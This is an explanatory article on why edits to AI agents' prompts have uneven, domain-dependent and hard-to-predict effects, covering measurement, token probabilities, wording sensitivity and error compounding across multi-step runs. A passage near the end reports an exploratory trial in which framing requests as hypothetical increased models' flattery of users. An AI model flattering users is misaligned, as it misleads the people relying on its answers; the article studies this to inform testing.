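# Why the effects of prompt changes on AI agents vary by domain and are hard to predict

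## Prompt edits, agents and what counts as an effect

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, search documents and book appointments. A language model produces text in response to a prompt, which is all the text it receives before it responds. Part of the prompt, the developer's standing instructions, stays the same from one user to the next. Developers can edit those instructions in minutes to change how an agent behaves, without retraining the model.

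Adding the same sentence to a prompt can improve an agent's work in one domain (a field such as medicine, law or finance, with its own tasks, vocabulary and rules), make it worse in another and have no effect in a third. The person who wrote the sentence often cannot predict which will happen.

### An appointment agent

Suppose a medical clinic runs an agent that books appointments by chat. The developer has written a system prompt, a page of instructions telling the agent to greet the patient, ask for a name and date of birth, ask about new symptoms, find a free slot, book it and confirm. A patient then sends the user message "I need to see Dr Osei next week". The model receives both texts, along with descriptions of two tools, one for searching the calendar and one for entering a booking.

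The model writes a request to search the calendar because it cannot open the calendar itself. The software around the model carries out the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes either another request or a message to the patient. This loop repeats until the agent has made the booking or the patient has left. The harness is the software that supplies the prompt, the tools and the memory. A run is one complete attempt at the task, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of thoughts, tool calls and results.

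Terms vary between authors. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for a run and "transcript" for a trajectory. It also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The harness sends the system prompt with every request in the loop, as *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) explains for Ark, a small research agent. Each sentence in the system prompt is therefore present at every step of a run, including steps the writer didn't anticipate.

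Commercial agents send their models far more text. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) intercepted the first request that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sent to its model, which was 74,078 characters long. The system prompt made up 13% of the request, the tool definitions 77%, and the researchers' one-line test message 0.03%. One tool description was longer than all the other instruction text and included a rule about when the model may use the tool. Standing instructions can therefore appear outside the system prompt, and changing a tool's description can also change how an agent behaves.

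### The effect of an edit

The clinic's patients complain that the agent writes too much, so the developer makes a prompt edit, adding "Be brief." to the system prompt. The developer tries the agent once and gets a shorter conversation and a correct booking. The next day the agent books a patient without asking about new symptoms.

That one run does not show that the edit caused the problem. At each point in its response, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs with the same prompt and the same patient can therefore diverge after a few words. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at one task in 90% of trials and at another in 50%. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. An edit changes how probable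 each behaviour is, and the clinic's agent may have skipped the question now and then before the edit too.

The effect of an edit on a behaviour is the rate of that behaviour under the new prompt minus its rate under the old one:

effect = rate under the new prompt − rate under the old prompt

Suppose the developer runs the agent 200 times with each prompt, on the same set of simulated patients. With the old prompt, the agent skips a required question in 40 runs, or 20%. With the new prompt, it skips one in 56 runs, or 28%. The effect is 28% − 20% = 8 percentage points, though chance alone can produce some gap between two batches of runs. This is also a 40% relative increase, because 56 is 1.4 times 40, so a report of "an 8% rise" would leave it unclear whether the figure is relative or in percentage points.

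An edit has a separate effect on each behaviour measured, and eight points is only the effect on skipped questions. The same two words may have cut the average message from 60 words to 35 and left the share of correct bookings unchanged.

In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this definition to real edits of Skills, which are files of instructions that a coding agent can load for a particular kind of work. They used the files' revision histories to find rules that maintainers had added. For each rule, a language model wrote a user request that called for the rule without mentioning it. The researchers ran each request with the old file and with the new one, several times in most settings, and subtracted the old pass rate from the new. In a test with 80 tasks, the agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 62% of runs with the old file and 81%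 with the new one, an effect of 19 percentage points. An agent built on Devstral Small, a smaller open model, went from 44% to 80%.

An agent can take the required action and still do the job badly. When human judges assessed Sonnet's finished work without knowing which file the agent had used, the gain was about 6 points, too small to distinguish from zero with the number of tasks they had. The size of the gain also depends on which requests are tested. Every request behind these figures needed the new rule, but Wang and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of later work on the same files did. If the rule has no effect on the rest, the gain in taking the required action, which averaged 23 points over four agents, shrinks to about 6 points across all that later work.

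The subtraction isolates the effect of the edit only if the model, the tools and the mix of tasks stay the same. Outside the laboratory, they often change together. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the prompts that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used with successive models. The prompt for GPT-5.2 contained a rule against committing code (saving changes to the project's permanent history). The prompt for GPT-5.5 lacked this rule and had a longer section on personality. A user who noticed a difference between the two versions could not have known how much came from the wording and how much from the new model.

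### When the effect depends on something else

Suppose a company uses one system prompt for two agents, one that answers patients' questions and one that answers questions about contracts. The developer adds "Use plain, everyday words" to the prompt. Medical and legal reviewers then record the share of each agent's runs that end in an acceptable answer. These numbers are invented too.

| Domain | Old prompt | New prompt | Effect |
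|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 70% | 78% | +8 points |
| Law | 74% | 66% | −8 points |

This may be because patients follow plain instructions more easily, but a contract term such as "consideration" has an exact legal meaning that its everyday substitute loses. When the effect of an edit depends on the domain, this is called an interaction. Its size here is the difference between the two effects, 8 − (−8) = 16 points. The gap between 70% and 74% in the first column is not part of the interaction because it existed before the edit.

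If the two agents handle equal numbers of questions, the combined score is 72% both before and after the edit, so a developer who looks only at that score will conclude that the sentence did nothing. An interaction can also occur when both effects have the same sign. If the edit had raised the score by eight points in medicine and two in law, the interaction would be six points, and a developer who tested only in medicine would still have predicted the wrong effect for law.

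Domain is one of several things an effect can depend on. Another is the harness, whose influence can differ between models. In the tests above, Wang and colleagues placed the instruction file directly in the prompt. They then repeated the tests with the same revisions and tasks, but put only the file's name and description in the prompt, so the agent had to decide whether to open the file. The effect fell from 36 points to 13 on Devstral's agent and stayed at 19 on Sonnet's.

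Wang and colleagues also tested whether an added rule helps older models more or less than newer ones from the same family. In their main analysis, they found no reliable difference across 12 comparisons between generations. The rules had an average effect of 41 points in single answers, and the data made a gap of more than about 8 points between generations unlikely. All the rules were concrete ones that name a command, a file path or an identifier, so the result may not apply to much vaguer instructions such as "Be brief."

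### Edits, rewordings and users' messages

A prompt edit is a deliberate change to an agent's standing instructions. Some edits are meant to change behaviour. Adding "Be brief", for example, succeeds if the agent's messages get shorter and the rest of its work stays as good as before. Other edits are rewordings, which change the phrasing but are meant to keep the meaning. A developer may replace "Ask for the patient's date of birth" with "Request the patient's date of birth", perhaps to match the style of the other instructions. The developer hopes this rewording will have no effect on anything the agent does, and would be surprised if it did.

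A patient who types "pls move my appt to fri" instead of a full sentence also changes the text that reaches the model, but nobody has edited the agent. The developer does not control that message. An experiment that varies users' phrasing measures how well an agent copes with different people, not what happens when a developer adds a sentence that will be present in every conversation.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it adds a new demand, since a two-word change can add one and a rewritten paragraph may not. Wang and colleagues tested whether models still followed a rule in an instruction file after revisions that left the rule alone and changed only the prose or examples. Compliance changed by less than 2 points on average across four models. This is reassuring for small changes around a fixed rule, though increases and decreases could cancel out in the average.

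### What developers change in practice

Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) published the first large count of prompt changes in *Prompting in the Wild*. They searched the histories of 243 public Python projects up to August 2024 and found 1,262 changed prompts. Many of these combined several changes, so the researchers coded 1,463 changes and sorted all but about 1% of them into eight types.

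| Type of change | What the developer did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Put in a new instruction, example or other component | 30.1% |
| Modification | Altered the meaning of an existing component | 25.5% |
| Rephrasing | Changed the wording and kept the meaning | 17.4% |
| Removal | Took a component out | 8.8% |
| Formatting | Changed the template, spacing or appearance | 7.9% |
| Correction | Fixed spelling or grammar | 4.9% |
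| Generalization | Replaced fixed text with a placeholder | 2.3% |
| Restructuring | Reordered components without adding or removing content | 2.0% |

More than half of the prompt changes were additions or modifications. Rephrasing, formatting, correction and restructuring, which leave the intended meaning alone, made up 32%. When developers added, modified or removed a component, 60% of the time it was an instruction or constraint on how the model should do its task. They almost never changed the task itself. The boundaries between types are unclear. When two of the researchers coded the same sample independently, their labels overlapped by 65%.

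The study is now dated, because its prompts served programs that asked a model for a database query or a translation, and few resembled the long instructions that agents get today. More recently, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 files of standing instructions that software projects keep for coding agents. In a sample of 100 later changes to these files, developers added instructions in 66 and altered existing ones in 32, while deletions were less common. But half of the 155 files that *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined had not changed since they were created.

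In the newest count, Paixão and colleagues compared consecutive releases of five coding agents and found that 29% of the 1,867 steps from one release to the next changed the instructions or the tools. Across all these steps, the companies that build the agents added 3,108 segments of instruction text, each about a sentence long, removed 2,751 and modified 537. So these prompts do not simply accumulate rules, although the earlier counts might suggest that they do. Claude Code's policy on comments, the explanatory notes that programmers leave in code, changed five times. For 186 releases its instructions banned comments unless the user asked for them, and a later version had the model match the amount of commenting already in the project.

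Developers seldom write down why they edit a prompt. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that only 21.9% of the messages accompanying the changes mentioned the prompt, and most of those were as general as "Update prompts". Paixão and colleagues, who also read the surrounding discussions for the four agents with public code, found a reason for the instruction change itself in 48% of cases. Without a stated purpose, a later reader cannot check whether the edit did what was intended.

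Tests are even rarer. Tafreshipour and colleagues could rerun only seven of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, because the others lacked suitable test cases or example inputs. Seven projects are far too few to estimate how often edits work. In four of them, the model's responses changed as the developers intended, and in two they did not change despite substantial edits. In the seventh, the response changed, but not as the developers wanted, and it included material unrelated to the edit.

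## How wording changes a single response

An edit to an agent's instructions changes the probabilities of the words the agent writes next. The agent draws each word of a response from those probabilities, so a two-word edit such as "Be brief" can change a response at its first word or its fiftieth.

### From the prompt to the next word

Software first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, the list for each token takes in information only from the tokens to its left. As Liu and Chu (2026) describe in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, by the end of the stack the list at the last position, called a hidden state, holds information from the whole prompt. The model uses it to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary,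 and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next.

The tokens of an instruction such as "Be brief." change the hidden state, which changes the scores. No separate component enforces the instruction. Developers train models to follow instructions, which makes compliance likely but does not guarantee it.

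Suppose the clinic's agent is about to begin a message, and only two first words have any real chance. "Have" would open the question "Have you had any new symptoms?", and "Dr" would open "Dr Osei is free on Tuesday." With two candidates, the probability depends only on *d*, the score of "Have" minus the score of "Dr":

probability of "Have" = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If *d* is 1, the agent asks the question with a probability of 73%. If "Be brief." lowers *d* to 0, the probability falls to 50%, a drop of 23 percentage points. If another patient has mentioned a rash, so that *d* starts at 5, lowering it by 1 reduces the probability from 99.3% to 98.2%, a drop of about one point. The same change in scores has a much larger effect when two words have similar scores than when one scores far higher. These numbers are invented, and in a real model the size of the change in scores would also vary with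 the rest of the text.

The first word also affects the rest of the response, because it becomes part of the text that the model continues. For example, a message that opens by offering a free slot on Tuesday is less likely to address symptoms.

### What else an instruction conveys

Developers train a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text before they train it to follow instructions. Wording in that text varies with the setting. For example, "The patient presents with" is common in clinicians' notes and rare in text messages. A phrase in a prompt therefore makes the model more likely to match other features of the text where that phrase usually appears, such as its vocabulary, length or formality.

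An instruction can change parts of a response that it doesn't mention. A developer who adds "You are a senior cardiologist" may want more accurate answers about the heart. But senior cardiologists often write for other doctors, so the response can also use abbreviations and leave out explanations that a patient needs. Similarly, an instruction written in slang may make the replies more casual, even if it doesn't ask for a casual tone.

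Such cues can also help. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares "Check the inputs" with "Validate function parameters". The first could mean checking the data's type or whether the values make sense. The second is a programmer's phrase, which makes the model much more likely to interpret the instruction as a programmer would.

### A formula for sensitivity

Liu and Chu wanted to explain why two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different probabilities. They treat the layers above a chosen point in the model as a mathematical function. A hidden state goes in, and the logarithm of one token's probability comes out. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by using its slope there, as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve. For two prompts, it gives:

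Δ log π(y | h) = ∇ₕ log π(y | h₀)ᵀ Δh + O(‖Δh‖²)

- h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states that the two prompts produce at the chosen layer, and Δh is the difference h₁ − h₀.
- y is the token of interest, such as the letter of the correct answer, and π(y | h) is its probability given the hidden state.
- Δ log π(y | h) is the change in the logarithm of that probability, log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀).
- ∇ₕ log π(y | h₀) is the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each number in the hidden state. The raised T means that each slope multiplies the matching difference in Δh, and the products are then added up.
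- ‖Δh‖ is the distance between the two hidden states, and O(‖Δh‖²) is the error from treating a curve as a straight line. It shrinks quickly as the states get closer.

Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the slopes are 0.5 and −0.2 and the differences are 1 and 2, the change is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1, which makes the token about 1.1 times as probable. The second number changed more than the first, but its slope is negative, so it cancels most of the first number's effect.

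Liu and Chu then leave out the error term and derive an upper limit on the change:

|Δ log π(y | h)| ≤ ‖∇ₕ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖

The change is at most the steepness of the function times the distance between the hidden states. In the small example, this limit is about 1.2, which is twelve times the actual change.

They measured both quantities in 11 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates that word the same multiple-choice question differently. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70. The slopes shrank, but the product of distance and slope still rose. By contrast, an image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. So these language models do not reduce two phrasings of a question to a single internal representation of its meaning.

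To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, Liu and Chu copied the hidden state from one prompt into the model's processing of the other. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability on a set of science questions had been 2.49, meaning one prompt made the answer about 12 times as probable as the other. Copying the state three-quarters of the way through the layers cut the gap to 0.73, or a factor of about 2. Some of that reduction comes from the test itself, because the remaining layers start from a shared state.

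Among small changes to a prompt, typing errors moved the model's hidden states furthest in most comparisons, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. A misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged.

The formula is much less useful for predicting what a given edit will do. The answer may change little even when the limit is high, and the limit can't be used to tell whether the answer will get better or worse. The straight-line approximation is reliable only when the hidden states are close, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors. They also analyse one token at a time, whereas a message to a patient contains dozens of tokens. Developers who rent a commercial model usually have no access to its hidden states or gradients.

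Templates treated as having the same meaning may also request different kinds of reply. Three of the 12 templates included an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D, several others ended with "Answer:", which makes a letter a natural reply, and the rest had neither. When a bare letter is less probable after the last group, the model may be about to write a full sentence instead, so part of the measured sensitivity may be a reasonable response to a different request.

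### Average quality and spread

If rewordings have uneven effects, a developer might hope to find prompts that work well however they are phrased. Xie and colleagues looked for such prompts using 12,000 instructions from a public collection, covering tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. A language model wrote ten variants of each instruction, making 132,000 prompts with the originals. Two variants restructured the sentences, two added irrelevant background, two changed the style, two made the request vaguer, and two introduced typing errors and other noise. A second model, Qwen-plus, answered every prompt, and a third, Grok-4-fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100.

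For each instruction, the researchers calculated the mean of its 11 scores and their standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. Instructions with higher means had smaller spreads. The line that best fits the data is:

mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

Instructions with larger standard deviations tend to have lower means. On the fitted line, a standard deviation of 5 corresponds to a mean of about 88, and a standard deviation of 15 to a mean of about 77. The line accounts for 70% of the variation in means between instructions. Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law.

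Much of this pattern may be arithmetic, because a single failure both lowers the mean and widens the spread. If all 11 answers score 90, the standard deviation is 0. If one of them drops to 35, the mean falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. A mean close to 100 also leaves little room for variation. Easy tasks would produce the same pattern, because a model can answer them well however the user asks.

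The scoring probably also widened the spread. Grok-4-fast scored all 11 answers together, with instructions to use the full range and give different scores even to answers that differed only slightly. Qwen-plus answered each variant just once, so the spread also includes ordinary differences between runs. A vaguer request also differs slightly in meaning from the original.

Xie and colleagues found that specialist terms and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast", were unusually common in instructions with high means and small spreads. They built a program that rewrites prompts to include both and tested it on 2,000 samples in each of six types of task. The table gives the language-model judge's scores.

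| Task | Mean, original prompt | Mean, rewritten prompt | Spread, original prompt | Spread, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

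The spread fell everywhere, but in health and creative writing the average fell too, so making answers more consistent does not necessarily make them better. Xie and colleagues suggest that the added constraints rule out some unusual but excellent answers. They still recommend the constraints for health, where they value predictability more than style.

The rewriting also changed what the prompts asked for. In one example, "Write a python function to sort a list" became a request for a particular sorting method, with conditions on speed and empty lists. The rewritten prompt has fewer acceptable answers, so some loss of variety was inevitable.

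### Frames, salience and construal

An average score can hide a change in how a model reaches its answers. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues borrow three terms from linguistics to describe such changes. A frame is the criterion the model uses to judge an input. Salience is how much some pieces of information stand out over others. Construal is the kind of problem the input appears to pose. They tested each on three small open models, changing only the instructions.

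One study tested how the framing of instructions affects models' answers by asking them whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. With neutral instructions, Qwen3-4B recognised 81% of the contradictions and 87% of the implications. With instructions that emphasised contradiction, it recognised 97% of the contradictions but only 78% of the implications, and its overall accuracy barely changed, from 85.8% to 86.4%. The same instructions raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered SmolLM2-1.7B's by 1.8 points, so the effect depended on the model.

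The test of salience paired claims with sentences of possible evidence. When the instructions emphasised refuting evidence, Mistral correctly rejected 30% of the refuted claims, up from 11%, but correctly accepted only 38% of the supported claims, down from 71%. A developer who tested this change only on refuted claims would have missed the drop in accuracy on supported ones.

Changes in construal, or how the prompt presents the task, had weaker effects. The models answered questions that require two or more facts and listed the supporting sentences. One version of the instructions asked for a direct answer, and another presented the task as finding the link between two facts. Mistral's answers scored 0.541 with both, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. But the match between the sentences it chose and the correct supporting sentences fell from 0.636 to 0.619.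 The wording changed the evidence Mistral chose but not the quality of its answers, although a gap this small could be chance.

A change in wording can leave the answer correct but change the evidence given for it, which matters when somebody relies on that evidence. A lawyer cannot use a correct answer that cites the wrong clause, and a test that scores only the final answer will miss the error.

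The three terms describe what an instruction emphasises, not a mechanism inside the model. Kim and colleagues wrote only a few prompts by hand for each test, so they could not separate the effect of, for example, a contradiction frame from the effect of its particular wording. They suggest testing many paraphrases of each prompt to separate the two.

### Instructions that interfere with one another

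A system prompt usually contains many instructions, and all of them act on the same set of scores, so they can interfere with each other even when they don't contradict each other. For example, an agent can follow both "Be brief" and "Ask about new symptoms" by asking a short question. But every question makes the conversation longer, so an instruction that favours short conversations also makes the agent less likely to ask.

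*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that help people stay in control of their own decisions, with 500 simulated user messages for each behaviour. One of the behaviours is asking a clarifying question when a request lacks crucial information. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% on it, far above most models of its time. Almost any addition to the message lowered that score, including a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant.

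The word limit may have reduced clarifying questions because a model with little space may use it for an answer. The other addition does not obviously conflict with asking questions, but perhaps the phrase "helpful assistant" made an immediate answer more likely, since many texts portray assistants who answer at once. Sturgeon and colleagues did not find such sensitivity in other models and behaviours, and they do not establish when it occurs. A developer therefore could not have assumed that a finding about one model would apply to another.

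Adding a rule to a prompt can also lower the share of responses that follow every rule, even if it doesn't interfere with the older rules. If an agent follows each of 20 rules in 98% of its responses, and failures on different rules are independent, it will follow all 20 in 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of its responses. With 40 such rules, the share falls to about 45%.

Interference would instead reduce compliance with the older rules themselves. A developer can tell the two apart only by scoring each rule separately. To detect interference, the developer has to compare the whole prompt with and without the new instruction, because testing that instruction alone leaves out the rules it might interfere with.

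### How far sensitivity persists in recent models

Much of the concern about wording began with older models. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that changing only a prompt's formatting led to large differences in performance. A developer in 2026 may reasonably ask whether this concern is out of date, especially as Liu and Chu's experiments also used small models, some of them from 2019.

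The evidence from newer models is mixed. Format still affected answers in early trials by Sturgeon and colleagues (2025), where models chose multiple-choice options that were inconsistent with their free-form answers, so the researchers dropped the multiple-choice format. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary rewording of patients' questions still shifts the diagnoses that leading models list.

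Other behaviour changes much less with wording. Sturgeon and colleagues used a language model to grade all the responses against a list of specific faults, each with a fixed number of points to deduct. They worded the introduction to this list in three ways and compared the grades. Agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, and 0.90 when they shuffled the order of the faults. Some disagreement would be likely even with identical wording, so the rewording probably caused less of it than these figures suggest. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that models kept following a concrete rule when only the prose around it changed. In both cases, the model had a specific criterion to apply, which left less for the surrounding words to influence.

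Alignment tests, which measure behaviours such as honesty and flattery, rarely have such precise criteria. A small exploratory trial in mid-2026 varied seven user messages in 26 ways and gave each version to 14 models of widely differing ability. The results were noisy. More capable models were not consistently steadier, and changes of tone or framing did not consistently matter more than typing errors. In the flattery test, though, almost all the models' scores changed more when the wording changed than when the same message was repeated. Presenting a request as hypothetical reliably increased flattery, mainly in a few of the weaker models. Seven messages, with four repeats of each variation, are too few to establish a general pattern, and the trial did not vary system prompts.

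New models can also behave differently from old ones before anyone edits the prompt. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.1% on asking clarifying questions, and the October version scored 66.9%. An instruction that discourages questions could have lowered the October score by dozens of points, but the June score by at most 1.1 points. Sturgeon and colleagues also measured how often models declined to act as a user's partner or close friend. Both versions scored about 90%, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. An instruction to keep its distance from users would have been almost redundant for the earlier models but might have made a large difference for the later one. A developer who removed that instruction as unnecessary in 2024 would have had reason to test it again in 2025.

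## How a small change spreads through a run

At each step, the harness sends the system prompt and the whole conversation back to the model. A prompt edit therefore acts on the model repeatedly during a run, and any difference it makes to one response becomes part of the prompt for the next.

### How differences grow or disappear

Suppose a patient with a new rash asks the clinic's agent for an appointment. With the old prompt, the agent asks about symptoms, learns of the rash and searches for an urgent slot. With "Be brief." added to the prompt, it skips the question and searches for a routine slot. The calendar returns a different list, so the agent offers a later date and the patient waits a week longer than necessary.

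The harness can correct the same omission. If the booking tool rejects requests that have no entry for symptoms, the agent receives an error message, asks the patient about their symptoms and books the urgent slot, which adds a few steps to the run.

Other differences disappear without any correction. The edit may shorten a thought from "I should look at Dr Osei's calendar for next week" to "Check Osei, next week". If both thoughts lead to the same calendar search, the agent gets the same list, though the shorter thought stays in the conversation and could still affect a later step.

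A difference of one token can change an outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent built on Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs used the same prompt and a setting that makes the model pick the most probable token each time. The first 93 tokens matched, the next one differed, and one run succeeded while the other failed. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that small differences in tool results can also send an agent down a different path, even with that setting.

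### Compounding over steps

The simplest model of a long run treats it as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, then:

probability that the whole run succeeds = pⁿ

Suppose an edit lowers the success rate of each step from 99% to 98%.

| Steps in the run | All succeed at 99% per step | All succeed at 98% per step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 points |
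| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% | 24.1 points |
| 200 | 13.4% | 1.8% | 11.6 points |

If an agent succeeds at 99% of steps with one prompt and 98% with another, the one-point difference per step becomes a 24-point difference in success rate over 50 steps. The gap is widest at about 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this is also where the success rate at 99% per step falls below one half. In longer runs the gap narrows because the agent fails most of the time with either prompt.

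The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that an error at one step doesn't make an error at another more or less likely, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Real agents break all of these assumptions.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that a constant failure rate could explain why agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. Under this model, an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a human would need, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), later analyses fitted more flexible curves, and Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate instead declines as a task goes on.

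That paper argues that the decline in the failure rate may be an illusion. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, the average failure rate starts at 5.5% per step. After 30 steps most runs on hard tasks have already failed, so the average among the remaining runs is about 1.5%, even though the chance of failure per step hasn't fallen in any run. The success rates of different tasks therefore can't show whether agents become more reliable during a run.

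### Recovery and repeated errors

Suppose an agent makes an error in 2% of its steps but repairs three-quarters of its errors before they do lasting harm. Then 0.5% of steps lead to failure, and about 78% of 50-step runs succeed, compared with 36% for an agent that makes no repairs. A prompt edit that halves the error rate to 1% raises the first agent's success rate to 88%, a gain of 10 points, compared with 24 points for the agent that makes no repairs.

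An edit can also change how often an agent repairs its errors. "Be brief." might leave the error rate at 2% but make the agent check its work less, so that it repairs only half of its errors. Success then falls from 78% to 61%, though a test of single steps would show no change. These numbers are invented, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which a run is either sound, contaminated by an error or failed. In that model, survival over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects and recovers from errors.

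In an analysis of 2,518 trajectories cited by the same paper, agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Mistakes may also lead to more mistakes, because the model continues from text that already contains them. From a manual reading of failed runs, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that this pattern resembled roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. The paper acknowledges that judging whether a step was correct is subjective. A hard task could also cause both the early mistake and the later ones.

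If errors cluster in a few runs, the remaining runs do better than the formula predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. It treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful baseline that the evidence has not confirmed. A developer who measures an edit's effect on one step therefore can't use that measurement to calculate its effect on a 50-step run.

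### Rewording and the agent's later steps

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared two ways of altering a question without changing its correct answer. The first was rewording, which meant paraphrasing the question or replacing a few words with synonyms, such as "purchased" for "bought". The second was changing the presentation by reordering the sentences, altering the layout or inserting an irrelevant sentence.

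The study tested ten models on school arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions that require facts from several documents. The models either wrote out their reasoning before answering or alternated between thoughts and actions. The tests covered 68 configurations and about 11,150 altered questions. An answer to an altered question counted as inconsistent if it differed from the same agent's answer to the original, whether or not either was correct.

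Rewordings produced inconsistent answers 19.69 percentage points more often than changes of presentation did. The rate was higher for rewordings in 64 of the 68 configurations. Zhang and Guo matched the two groups by how many characters the changes affected, so larger edits do not explain the difference.

To see where the runs diverged, the researchers recorded 1,800 runs of an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B. The first action usually stayed the same after a rewording, so a developer who checked only that action would usually have missed the divergence. From the second step, the agent's thoughts were less similar to those in the original run after a rewording than after a change of presentation. The gap in similarity was 5.6 points at the second step and 9.3 at the third. Divergence also lasted longer after a rewording, but only by 0.17 steps on average.

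Despite that divergence in its thoughts, this model usually reached the same conclusion. In the configurations where Zhang and Guo expected the clearest effect, rewording made its answers inconsistent only 1.08 points more often than changes in presentation did.

The 19.69-point gap also depends heavily on one family of models, Qwen. Without the Qwen models, the gap is 11.10 points, which implies an average of about 40 points for the Qwen configurations. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, wrote the rewordings, and Qwen2.5-7B checked that they kept the meaning. If a rewording changed the meaning and the checker missed it, a different answer may have been correct. When a judge from another family reviewed a sample of the decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 configurations. Zhang and Guo's own breakdown of 28 configurations shows a positive gap in 14, which is hard to reconcile with the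 reported positive gap in 64 of 68.

They also didn't subtract the variation between identical runs. They compared each altered question with one run on the original and report no repeats of that run. Chance variation raises the inconsistency rate for both kinds of change, so much of it should cancel out in the difference between the two rates. But without repeats, we can't tell from either rate alone how often a rewording caused a different answer. Runs can also diverge early without any rewording. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60% of first divergences between identical runs came within the first two steps.

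Seven of the ten main models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, the tasks are short, and the changes were made to users' questions rather than to a system prompt.

### More work for the same result

A prompt edit can multiply the work an agent does in a run while barely changing the outcome. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), Weinberger and Hozez, who work at the company PointFive, gave agents 24 small programming tasks. They added instructions to the user's request while keeping the task, model and harness the same, then scored the finished code with tests, some of which the agents couldn't see.

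One instruction told the agent to develop several approaches, compare their trade-offs and implement the best. Another told it to work efficiently, make the smallest sufficient change and stop once the tests passed. The table shows how each instruction affected the number of reasoning tokens, the tokens a model writes while it thinks, on eight tasks reserved for a final check. A value of 2 means twice as many as with the original request.

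| Model | Several approaches | Work efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.92 | 0.97 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.40 | 1.06 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 5.98 | 0.98 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2.44 | 1.16 |
| Inkling | 5.08 | 1.04 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.18 | 0.48 |

Asking for several approaches increased every model's reasoning by a factor of 2.4 to 7.4. Across the wider set of runs, agents succeeded 96.5% of the time with the original request and 95.2% with the added instruction. The researchers could detect only differences of about 2.8 points or more, so a small benefit or harm remains possible. Almost none of their tasks depended on choosing between designs, where comparing approaches seems most likely to help.

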